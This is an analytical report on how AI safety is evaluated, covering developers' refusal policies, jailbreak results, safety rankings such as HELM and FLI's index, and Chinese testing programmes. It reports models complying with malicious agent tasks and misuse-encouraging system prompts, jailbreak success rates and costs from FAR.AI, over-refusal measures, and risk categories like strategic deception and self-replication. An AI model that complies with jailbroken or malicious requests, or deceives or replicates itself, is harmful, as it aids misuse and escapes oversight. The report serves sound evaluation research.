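The American company xAI leaves less to the deployer but sets a narrow rule for refusals. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a policy of refusing requests that show "a clear intent to violate the law" while avoiding needless refusals on sensitive or disputed subjects. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, covers only criminal activity that "poses risks of severe harm to others", while the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), from June, covers "criminal or dual-use activity". Taken literally, the June wording would rule out much ordinary security and biology research,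 which xAI probably didn't intend. A tester who scored Grok against xAI's policy would get different results depending on which document they used.

Narrow refusal policies are not limited to open-weight developers, since the Grok models in these tests are closed. On Nous's test, Grok 4 scored 51.3, higher than any other company's model in the main ranking, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 5.6.

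OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitution are detailed, published rules for how their models should behave, including how they should refuse. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, quotes an OpenAI rule that a refusal should normally take one sentence. Anthropic's models did badly on that rule because many of their refusals were long and could seem judgmental. A model can therefore break a published rule even if it refuses everything it should.

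Other developers have made their intentions less clear. Meta wants companies to tailor Llama's safety to their own uses. Cisco's researchers attributed differences between models to priorities like this, and found that Alibaba's and DeepSeek's technical reports did not cover safety. The two companies may have described a safety policy elsewhere, but the omissions make it harder to judge whether their models are behaving as intended.

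### Four ways to tell them apart

Testers can look for the cause of a low refusal rate in four ways.

| Test | Result that points to a permissive policy | Result that points to failed training |
|---|---|---|
| Compare behaviour with published rules | The model answers what the rules allow | The model answers what the rules forbid |
| Compare direct requests with jailbreaks | The model answers both | The model refuses direct requests but answers jailbreaks |
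| Add a deployer's safety instructions | Refusals rise sharply | Refusals change little |
| Compare refusal rates across subjects | Refusals stop at a line the developer has described | Refusal rates differ widely among subjects that the developer treats alike |

Comparing a model's behavior with its developer's published rules gives the clearest evidence of whether a low refusal rate comes from policy or failed training, because the developer has stated its intention in advance. *BMMS* (2026) tested models against the rules that their developers mark as hard constraints. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's hard constraints in 58 of 160 tests (36.2%), while Claude Sonnet broke Anthropic's in 3 of 87 (3.4%) and Claude Haiku in none of 88. OpenAI's rules seem harder to follow, since the two Claude models broke its hard constraints about 19% of the time, but GPT-4o broke them nearly twice as often. GPT-4o's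 violations are failures of training, since OpenAI had clearly stated what it wanted, though GPT-4o is an old model and the constraints may cover more than refusals.

xAI's own results show both success and failure under one policy. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model answered almost none of several thousand requests that broke xAI's rules, and only 1% to 2% of them when users added a jailbreak. But on AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out openly malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment, it complied 30% of the time without any jailbreak. Those tasks show the clear criminal intent that xAI wants Grok to refuse, so a permissive policy can't explain the 30%. The refusals that xAI trained for chat had not fully carried over to agents.

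In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* reported that Grok's image generator had produced sexualised images of minors, apparently violating xAI's own acceptable use policy. The case involves images, not text refusals, but it shows that a company can market its product as less restrained than its rivals and still fail to enforce the limits it does set.

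When a developer has published no safety policy, testers can compare the model's own description of its policy with its answers to benchmark requests in separate conversations, as in the audit described in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026). This works for any model, but the description may be wrong, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the description or the behaviour departs from what the developer wanted. For its initial sorting of answers, the audit also searches for stock refusal phrases, the method that missed many of Claude Opus 5's refusals in Jordan's tests.

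### Jailbreaks and a deployer's instructions

A large gap in refusal rates between direct and jailbroken requests is good evidence of failed training, because a developer that didn't want refusals would have no reason to train the model to refuse direct requests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is the clearest example. It refused every direct harmful request in FAR.AI's test but failed 98% to 100% of the time under attack.

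Nous's RefusalBench suggests that DeepSeek's earlier R1-0528 had the same problem. CAISI's 94% compliance rate for R1-0528 under a jailbreak left it unclear whether the model had any refusals to overcome. On RefusalBench, which uses no jailbreaks, R1-0528 scored 16.7, almost the same as Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4 at 17.0. If the 166 prompts are spread evenly over the categories, 29 of every 32 earn points for an answer, and the model can have answered at most

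16.7% ÷ (29/32) ≈ 18%

of those. It therefore refused at least 82% of requests in the categories where Nous rewards answers. The two tests used different prompts, but the difference between refusing at least 82% and answering 94% is large enough to suggest that the jailbreak broke refusals that DeepSeek had trained.

V3.2 refused only one of 75 harmful biology requests, which doesn't fit this pattern. DeepSeek may have trained refusals less thoroughly in biology, or changed its approach between versions.

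Mistral designed its models to rely on a deployer's instructions, which makes them the natural place to test such instructions. Jiang and colleagues report that Mistral 7B with the safety prompt refused all 175 unsafe prompts in their test. They don't report a refusal rate without the safety prompt, so their result doesn't measure how much it added. Without a safety prompt, the model complied with even the worst unsafe requests on XSTest, which suggests that the prompt added a lot. The prompt slightly reduced the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, from 6.84 to 6.58, while Meta's longer prompt for Llama 2 reduced it to 6.38.

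These results show that a deployer could get Mistral 7B to refuse direct harmful requests, but not that the refusals would survive a jailbreak. They also don't show what Mistral intended, because a developer that neglected safety but trained its model to follow instructions would get the same result. Mistral's published statements are better evidence of its intent.

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more systematic design. It switches four safety instructions on and off without changing the model, which gives 16 combinations for each setting of a content filter. Two of the instructions cover jailbreaks and two cover malicious code, and 50 of the test prompts ask for such code. Running this design on several open-weight models would show how much each model's refusals depend on the deployer's choices, and whether a filter helps when the prompt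 is already good.

A model that follows its deployer's system prompt will also follow a malicious deployer's. In an automated audit, xAI found that Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of chat scenarios and 18% of agent scenarios. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, the rate rose to 32%, compared with 16% for the older Grok 4. xAI describes this as a side effect of training the model to follow system prompts better. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can write its system prompt, so leaving the limits to the deployer works only when the deployer is honest.

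### Refusals by subject

The most detailed test of refusals by subject is *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, June 2026), which covered five open-weight models from Google, Alibaba, Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek, with 12 to 70 billion parameters. Bugaud wrote 20 scenarios for each of seven kinds of harm, each in two versions, one asking the model to identify and analyse the harm and the other asking for help in committing it. Each model answered each version three times, for 4,200 interactions in total.

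Only the half that asked for help counts towards the compliance rate. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored the harmful guidance from 1 to 5 for usefulness, and Bugaud counted 3 or more as compliance. He then repeated the test on five closed models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and three versions of Claude.

| Kind of harm | Open-weight models | 95% interval | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 10–20% | 0.0% |
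| Corruption | 21.7% | 15–29% | 0.0% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 18–32% | 3.7% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 18–32% | 0.0% |
| Labour exploitation | 49.7% | 41–58% | 3.7% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 62–77% | 16.4% |
| Surveillance design | 85.7% | 80–91% | 9.4% |

A single model's results varied just as widely across kinds of harm. Mistral Nemo, the smallest model, helped with surveillance design in all 60 attempts but with trafficking in only 26.7%. Llama 3.3 helped with surveillance in 51.7% of attempts but never with environmental crime. In Bugaud's breakdown, the kind of harm explained 36% of the variation in scores and the choice of model only 15%.

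Failure to recognise the harm doesn't explain the high rates. In 79% of model-scenario pairs involving surveillance, the model identified the harm when asked to analyse it, and then gave useful guidance when asked to help. The figure for trafficking was 4%.

Bugaud observes that refusals roughly follow American criminal law. Trafficking, corruption, environmental crime and election offences all have dedicated statutes and enforcement agencies, while scientific fraud and surveillance mostly don't. A policy like xAI's, of refusing requests that show clear intent to break the law, would be expected to produce this pattern. The high compliance rates for surveillance could then reflect developers' policies. But Bugaud did not compare his results with any developer's published rules, and he lists other explanations, such as how often each harm appears in training data.

 

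Bugaud also chose the seven harms partly because their legal status differed, so the 71-point spread applies to these harms, not to harmful requests in general.

A blanket policy of leaving refusals to the deployer doesn't explain the results well. Bugaud used no system prompt, so under such a policy Mistral Nemo would have answered most trafficking requests, but it mostly didn't. Some refusals may appear without developers intending them. In its 2026 framework, xAI writes that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data", though it gives no figures. Llama 3.3 is harder to explain. It was the most restrictive of Bugaud's five models, with an average compliance rate of 16%, yet it refused almost nothing in the biology test. Meta's general wish that deployers should tailor safety can't explain both results, but a gap in the subjects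 its safety training covered might.

Scientific fraud and surveillance had the two highest compliance rates in both the open and closed models, but in opposite order. Several of the closed models' other rates were zero, so they can't be ranked. Bugaud's description of the closed models' pattern as identical in shape to the open models', at a lower level, is therefore too strong. The two OpenAI models also account for about nine-tenths of the closed models' compliance, and the three Claude models never exceeded 6.7% for any kind of harm.

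The gap between the two groups' averages, about 42% against 5%, doesn't isolate the effect of openness either. Bugaud ran the open models on his own machine, in compressed form and with no system prompt, but reached the closed ones through GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, a coding assistant with its own instructions and filters. GPT-5.2's rates may be too high because the filter rejected many requests, and those scenarios were left out of its results instead of being counted as refusals.

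No human checked the judge's scores. A second model, Llama 3.3, agreed with the judge on 95% of a sample of 140 answers, but two models can share the same mistakes. If only scores of 4 or 5 count as compliance, the rate falls to 56.7% for surveillance, 21.7% for scientific fraud and 1.7% for trafficking. Much of the help with scientific fraud was therefore of middling quality.

### Political censorship as evidence of choice

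CAISI's tests of political censorship are relevant to whether developers can train how models handle particular subjects when they want to. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. According to Ticong, DeepSeek's V3.1 did so in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

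CAISI repeated the test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so the scores can't be compared with those for V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, reports that the model's answers matched about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, it was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

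Moonshot and DeepSeek may have trained their models to answer this way, but the models could also have learned the talking points from Chinese-language text before any post-training. That would explain why the rate was much higher in Chinese. Comparing the finished models with their base models would help separate these causes, but CAISI reports results only for the finished ones.

Outright refusals are harder to attribute to background text. Semafor reports that DeepSeek's V4 Flash either refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to China in tests by CTGT, a San Francisco AI company. CTGT then trained a smaller model on V4 Flash's outputs and compared the two on 152 prompts about China, each paired with a control. The smaller model did not pick up the censorship. This suggests that the censorship was tied to particular subjects and didn't spread through V4 Flash's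 other answers, as one would expect if DeepSeek had trained for it. But CTGT studied only one pair of models, didn't test ordinary safety refusals and sells distilled models itself.

If these companies did train their models to follow an official line on Tiananmen Square, they have some ability to shape answers by subject. When a Chinese model readily answers direct requests for harmful help, it is then more likely that its developer gave refusals low priority than that it lacked the technique to train them. Giving refusals low priority is still different from deciding that the model should answer.

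The argument is much weaker for models that refuse direct requests but fail under jailbreaks. CAISI asked political questions directly, so its results don't show that the censorship would survive an attack. Even without an attack, the behaviour was far from uniform, as Kimi's rate fell from 26% to 7% when the questions were in English. Training a model to respond in a certain way to plain questions is easier than making that behaviour withstand jailbreaks, and DeepSeek had already trained V4-Pro to refuse plain harmful requests.

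A fairer test would use the same jailbreaks on political questions and on requests for harmful help. If a model still gave the official answers to political questions but complied with the harmful requests, its developer probably put more effort into censorship than into preventing misuse. If the jailbreaks worked on both, the developer probably doesn't know how to make either behavior resist them.

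## Safety indices and leaderboards

The open-weight models in Bugaud's study helped with 15% to 86% of requests, depending on the kind of harm, and a ranking has to reduce results like these to one number or grade. Some rankings score how models behave on test prompts, while others score what companies do and publish, such as whether they have a written safety framework. A company can do well on one kind and badly on the other. For example, Alibaba's closed model Qwen3.6-Max has the highest score of eight flagship models on one behaviour ranking, but Alibaba gets a D- on a prominent ranking of company conduct.

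### From many tests to one score

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University (2024) built *HELM Safety* because developers reported results on different safety tests, or on very few. It combines five existing tests that together cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

| Test | Contents | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 harmful requests | Refusing |
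| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 short, blatantly harmful requests | Refusing |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 attempts by testers to draw out harmful answers | Staying harmless |
| XSTest | 450 prompts, some safe and some unsafe | Answering the safe ones and refusing the others |
| BBQ | 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social groups | Choosing the unbiased answer |

Software scores BBQ by checking whether the model chose the correct option. For the other four tests, two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rate each answer, and HELM averages their ratings. The overall score is the plain average of the five test scores, from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. BBQ, which doesn't test refusal, therefore counts as much as HarmBench.

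Kaiyom and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, but it often refused to grade harmful text. It graded only 72.8% of the HarmBench answers from DBRX, one of the weakest models in the study. Leaving the ungraded answers out of a ranking would probably exclude many of the worst ones and make such a model look safer than it is.

HELM sends HarmBench's requests unaltered, without the 16 attack methods that Mazeika and colleagues used, so its HarmBench score measures refusal of direct requests, not resistance to jailbreaks. When Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on a version with automated jailbreaks, scores fell by an average of 25.9% and the models' ranking changed. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, scored at least 0.10 below Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on the direct requests. With jailbreaks, it scored 0.630, slightly above all three.

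AIR-Bench, which Stanford also hosts, takes its categories from government regulations and company policies. It has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories, and its score is the share of requests that a model appropriately refuses. All the prompts are meant to break a policy, so AIR-Bench doesn't penalise over-refusal.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, averages scores from six tests on its dashboard, where lower scores are better. The tests cover attacks on agents, hazardous virology questions, overconfidence, lying under pressure, and harmful conduct in two sets of text-based games. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a ranking of company conduct, collected all three sets of scores in May 2026.

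| Model | Weights | HELM Safety | HarmBench part | XSTest part | AIR-Bench | CAIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max | closed | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | closed | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
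| GLM-5.1 | open | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | open | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

The three open-weight models have the lowest HELM Safety scores, but the other two rankings don't place them all below the closed models. GLM-5.1, one of the three, leads AIR-Bench and ranks above Qwen3.6-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the CAIS dashboard. Mistral Large 3 comes last on all three rankings, as one would expect, since its developer leaves much of the refusing to deployers.

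GLM-5.1's results are inconsistent. It scored 0.46 on XSTest. A model that refused all 450 prompts would score about 0.44, because 200 of them are unsafe. Heavy over-refusal would also explain GLM-5.1's first place on AIR-Bench. But a model that refused nearly everything would have scored higher than GLM-5.1's 0.81 on SimpleSafetyTests, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 1.00. Some of GLM-5.1's answers may have been blank or badly formatted.

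### Errors and gaps inside the averages

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ. Each question has three options, so random guessing would score about 0.33, and a zero almost certainly means the run failed. Gemini's published average of 0.87 is only possible if BBQ is left out. Mistral scored 0.14, also well below chance, but that result counted towards its average. Dropping BBQ for every model would put DeepSeek V4-Pro (0.89) just ahead of Gemini (0.87), and Mistral (0.81) ahead of GLM-5.1 (0.77).

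Gemini's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 can't be right either, because its scores on the benchmark's four parts range from 0.81 to 0.85.

On the CAIS dashboard, Qwen3.6-Max has no result for attacks on agents, and its score is the average of the other five tests. Leaving that test out for all the models would drop Qwen from fifth place to seventh of eight, behind DeepSeek V4-Pro.

None of these errors affects the gap between Mistral and the leaders, but they are large enough to reorder the middle of the table, where most comparisons between open and closed models fall.

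HELM runs its tests without a system prompt, which is close to the state in which people download an open-weight model. Kaiyom and colleagues don't discuss filters, so any filters that providers kept on may have affected the closed models' scores.

Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, which covers HELM results for 81 models, marks that test as saturated, meaning that scores are too high to separate the models. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, Stanford stopped planning new evaluations for its official HELM leaderboards on 1 June 2026. GLM-5.2 came out two weeks later, so it probably won't appear on them.

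### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons gives models grades instead of scores. Its *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes 12 hazard categories and about 24,000 prompts, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. A group of specially tuned models judges whether each answer violates a written standard. The share of violating answers determines one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

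The grades are relative to two "accessible" open-weight systems. A model that performs about as well as those two gets Good, so the grade depends partly on how safe they were. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that the first version was also limited to English and single exchanges.

The jailbreak version of the benchmark has grade boundaries at 46.3%, 23.1%, 7.7% and 0.1% violating answers. The first three are consistent with 3, 1.5 and 0.5 times a reference rate of about 15.4%. Systems with violation rates of 8% and 23% both get the grade Good. Excellent requires fewer than one violating answer in 1,000, and no system has earned it.

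MLCommons's AILuminate lists "bare models", which have no external guardrails, separately from complete AI systems. In the French-language results, two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini, are graded Good as bare models. These grades fairly reflect what a downloader gets, but neither model is close to the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

The jailbreak results are less useful for comparing open and closed models because MLCommons anonymized all 39 systems. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that 35 of them got a lower grade under attack than without one, 29 by one level and six by two. The other four kept the same grade, and none did better than Good under attack.

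The French results exclude models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA because these providers either forbid benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit their results. MLCommons doesn't specify which applies to each provider or give their reasons. If developers that expect bad grades are more likely to withdraw, the published grades will be better than those of the market as a whole.

### The price of a jailbreak

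FAR.AI jailbroke DeepSeek's V4-Pro in May 2026 and started its own ranking in July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts, recombined the parts automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four closed models.

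xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across all subjects and only $24 in hacking. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI tested only closed models, with their providers' safeguards on, so the prices apply to the services people use. The highest price was more than 240 times the lowest.

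The low prices are also only estimates for an unskilled attacker. FAR.AI withheld some attacks and found that an expert could produce about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models.

### Two models that swap places

The weights in a combined score can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose a ranking uses only HELM's HarmBench and XSTest scores, with a weight w on HarmBench and 1 − w on XSTest. The scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro are

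Gemini: 0.87w + 0.75(1 − w) = 0.75 + 0.12w

DeepSeek: 0.68w + 0.90(1 − w) = 0.90 − 0.22w.

They are equal when 0.34w = 0.15, so when w is about 0.44.

| Weight on HarmBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.83 | DeepSeek |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.79 | Gemini |
| 70% | 0.83 | 0.75 | Gemini |

The models are the same under both weightings, and either weighting can be reasonable. Someone who runs a public chatbot for teenagers might choose 70%, while a company that uses the model only for its own staff might choose 30%.

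HELM runs HarmBench without jailbreaks. Using real jailbreak results instead would favour Gemini across a wider range of weights. Meta's tests broke Gemini 3.1 Pro 51% of the time, and FAR.AI's broke V4-Pro at least 98% of the time. These rates aren't comparable because the attacks were different, but replacing the HarmBench scores with 0.49 and 0.02 shows the direction of the effect. Gemini would then overtake V4-Pro at a weight of about 24% instead of 44%.

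XSTest isn't a pure measure of over-refusal either, since Röttger and colleagues included unsafe prompts. Gemini's score of 0.75 is also suspicious, because Jordan found that it refused only 0.4% of the safe prompts. If that held in HELM's run and every prompt counted equally, Gemini must have mishandled more than half of the unsafe prompts, which is hard to reconcile with its 0.93 on SimpleSafetyTests. If its true XSTest score were above 0.90, Gemini would beat DeepSeek at every weight, and the swap would result from a faulty run.

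### Grading companies: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition of its safety index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. FLI collected public documents, benchmark scores and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and sent the companies a survey.

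Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the domains that matched their expertise. FLI set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each expert decided which mattered most. FLI converted the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged the experts' grades for each domain, and averaged the six domains with equal weight.

| Company | Flagship model | Overall | Score | Current harms | Overall, winter 2025 |
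|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | closed | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | closed | C | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | closed | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | closed | D+ | 1.32 | D- | D |
| Z.ai | open | D- | 0.88 | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | closed | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- |
| xAI | closed | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | open | F | 0.47 | D- | D |
| Mistral | open | F | 0.33 | F | not graded |

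Four of the nine indicators for current harms are benchmarks, the only part of the index that measures how models respond to test prompts. The other indicators include watermarking, privacy, military use and safety incidents. Grok's benchmark scores were in the middle of the group, so xAI's F in this domain was due in large part to reports that Grok had produced sexual images of minors. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index's scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

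The other five domains cover matters that refusal tests cannot measure. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. That is a serious finding about the companies, but it does not show whether GPT-5.5 refuses harmful requests more often than GLM-5.1.

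Releasing a model's weights directly affects a company's score on two of the index's indicators. Companies score lower on protecting safeguards if they release the weights of their best model without making its refusals hard to remove, as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral do. They score higher on privacy because users can run the model on their own machines.

If the experts weighted the nine indicators for current harms equally, any one of them could change that domain's score by at most 4.3 ÷ 9, or about 0.48, and the overall score by about 0.08. Z.ai trails Google DeepMind by 1.13. The experts could have weighted one indicator more heavily, and open models may also lose points on the benchmarks because they lack filters, but openness alone can't explain a gap that size. Z.ai also scored higher on current harms than Meta and xAI, whose flagship models are closed.

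### Objections to the index

Companies can object that FLI grades what they publish and not what they do. FLI concedes in its report that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. The survey strengthens the objection because the five companies that answered it (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places. Answering counts as one indicator, but it also gives reviewers evidence that they don't have for the other four companies. The five may have scored higher partly because they answered, or companies with better practices may be more willing to answer. The index can't separate these explanations.

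A related complaint is that the index favours companies used to Western habits of voluntary reporting. FLI responded by giving the reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain, so that they would not assume a company had no policy where the law already imposed a duty. This probably helped the Chinese companies. The reviewers attributed the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation, and criticised Z.ai for deferring to government guidance instead of developing its own safety strategy. FLI also reports US allegations that both companies have military ties, along with the companies' denials.

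FLI's indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. This indicator measures agreement with a policy, and a developer could reject the ban and still train its models carefully. It is one of ten indicators for information sharing, so it can't have much effect on the overall grade.

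### The count of Chinese safety results

In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety results from nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, which leaves 13 with some disclosure but no matching result.

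Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes SemiAnalysis's method in more detail. The 857 releases consist of 741 product models and 116 research models. SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company had trained or tested a model for safety, and it did not apply a main model's result to other sizes or versions.

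The last rule greatly affects the percentages. If a company releases a model in ten sizes and publishes thorough tests of only the largest, its rate is 10%, while a company that releases only the largest size with the same tests has a rate of 100%. The rule is defensible because smaller versions can behave differently, as gpt-oss-20b did on OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy tests. But SemiAnalysis itself warns against ranking companies by these percentages, because they name and divide their releases differently.

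SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American developers, so the 3.6% can't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports with some major models, but they also release many smaller versions and updates. Sparse reporting extends beyond China, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that nearly all leading developers publish capability results while few report on responsible-AI benchmarks. SemiAnalysis's narrower and more informative finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

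DeepSeek has partly answered such criticism in its public account of its training. According to Arab48, the company says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, and uses specialised data to align its models with human values. SemiAnalysis wouldn't count this as a result, because an outsider can't check it against any particular model. But its finding covers only the documents it searched, and it doesn't claim that the tests never happened.

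A missing result and a bad result are therefore separate findings. xAI reported that Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of openly malicious agent tasks, so a count of disclosures would credit xAI for a result that shows unsafe behaviour. Meta's Muse Spark has no score on any of the four benchmarks in FLI's index, yet Meta ranks fourth. That rank is not evidence of how Muse Spark behaves, and Meta's own jailbreak tests gave very different results for two versions of the model.

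Outsiders can fill in missing results more easily when a model's weights are open. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and published its own safeguard tests a month after the release, without needing Z.ai's cooperation. But outsiders usually get the weights only at release, too late to influence it. So for open-weight models, the nine results published at or before launch matter more than the 31 published at any time, though neither press account separates open from closed releases.

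## Safety evaluations by Chinese institutions

SemiAnalysis counted the safety results that Chinese developers publish about their own models. Research institutes, universities and specialist groups in China also test these models, and some run the same tests on American models. Their results are a useful check on American findings because testers in the two countries have opposing national interests.

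### Who runs the tests

| Tester | Ties | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research institute | Chinese, American and French, both open and closed |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Institute under China's industry ministry | Chinese |
| Concordia AI | Social enterprise that writes risk frameworks with Shanghai AI Laboratory and Z.ai | Models from 15 developers worldwide |
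| Fudan University and partners | Universities in China, Australia and the United States | Chinese and American |
| Fangcun AI | Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University | DeepSeek's |

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works under the city government, released a benchmark of extreme risks (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026, *ForesightSafety Bench*). Researchers at Beihang University and the Chinese security company 360 tested DeepSeek's models in both Chinese and English (Ying, Zheng et al., 2025, *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*).

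CAICT has the most regular programme. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, Chinese companies register for the 2026 round, and CAICT tests their products in June and July, then issues certificates and publishes results. The tests cover much more than refusals, including smartphones and software development platforms.

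In July 2025 CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai on how safely they write code. It put one model in its lowest risk class, three in the next, nine at medium risk and two at high risk. CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, so companies often can't use them to choose a model. It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack, but that figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate.

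### Green, yellow and red zones

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models for seven large-scale risks. Its red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines mark concrete threat scenarios that could lead to them. The laboratory sets these lines by considering where people would use a model, who might misuse it and what it can do.

The lines divide models into three zones. Green means developers can deploy a model routinely and keep monitoring it. Yellow means they need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Red means they should suspend development or deployment until they have reduced the risk.

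| Risk | Result for the models tested in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most |
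| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

None of the 18 models, 13 open-weight and five closed, crossed a red line. The overall results separate reasoning models from others, but not open-weight models from closed ones. Both groups included reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528 and OpenAI's closed o4-mini.

The zone ratings are weak evidence that open and closed models are equally safe. The zones are broad, and several of the tests measure what a model can do, so a weak model can land in the green zone without any safety training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.9% on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks, against 50.3% for R1-0528 and 61.2% for o4-mini. A model that fails most ordinary tasks is unlikely to be able to copy itself to another server.

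The remedies also suit closed models better, because developers cannot control deployment once the weights are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues address this problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a November 2026 framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai. They write that many earlier protocols assumed the developer could restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. They recommend acting on lower levels of dangerous capability when a developer plans to release the weights. By that reasoning, a yellow result for persuasion is more serious for Llama than for GPT-4o.

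The framework leaves out loss-of-control risks, such as an agent that evades shutdown, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes them worse. They plan to add these risks if such evidence appears.

In February 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory updated five of its seven risk areas, all except collusion and biological and chemical weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 newer models: six Chinese open-weight models, two Chinese closed models, four American closed models and Google's open-weight Gemma 3. This selection is better than CAISI's 2025 selection for separating openness from country of origin, because CAISI tested no closed Chinese models.

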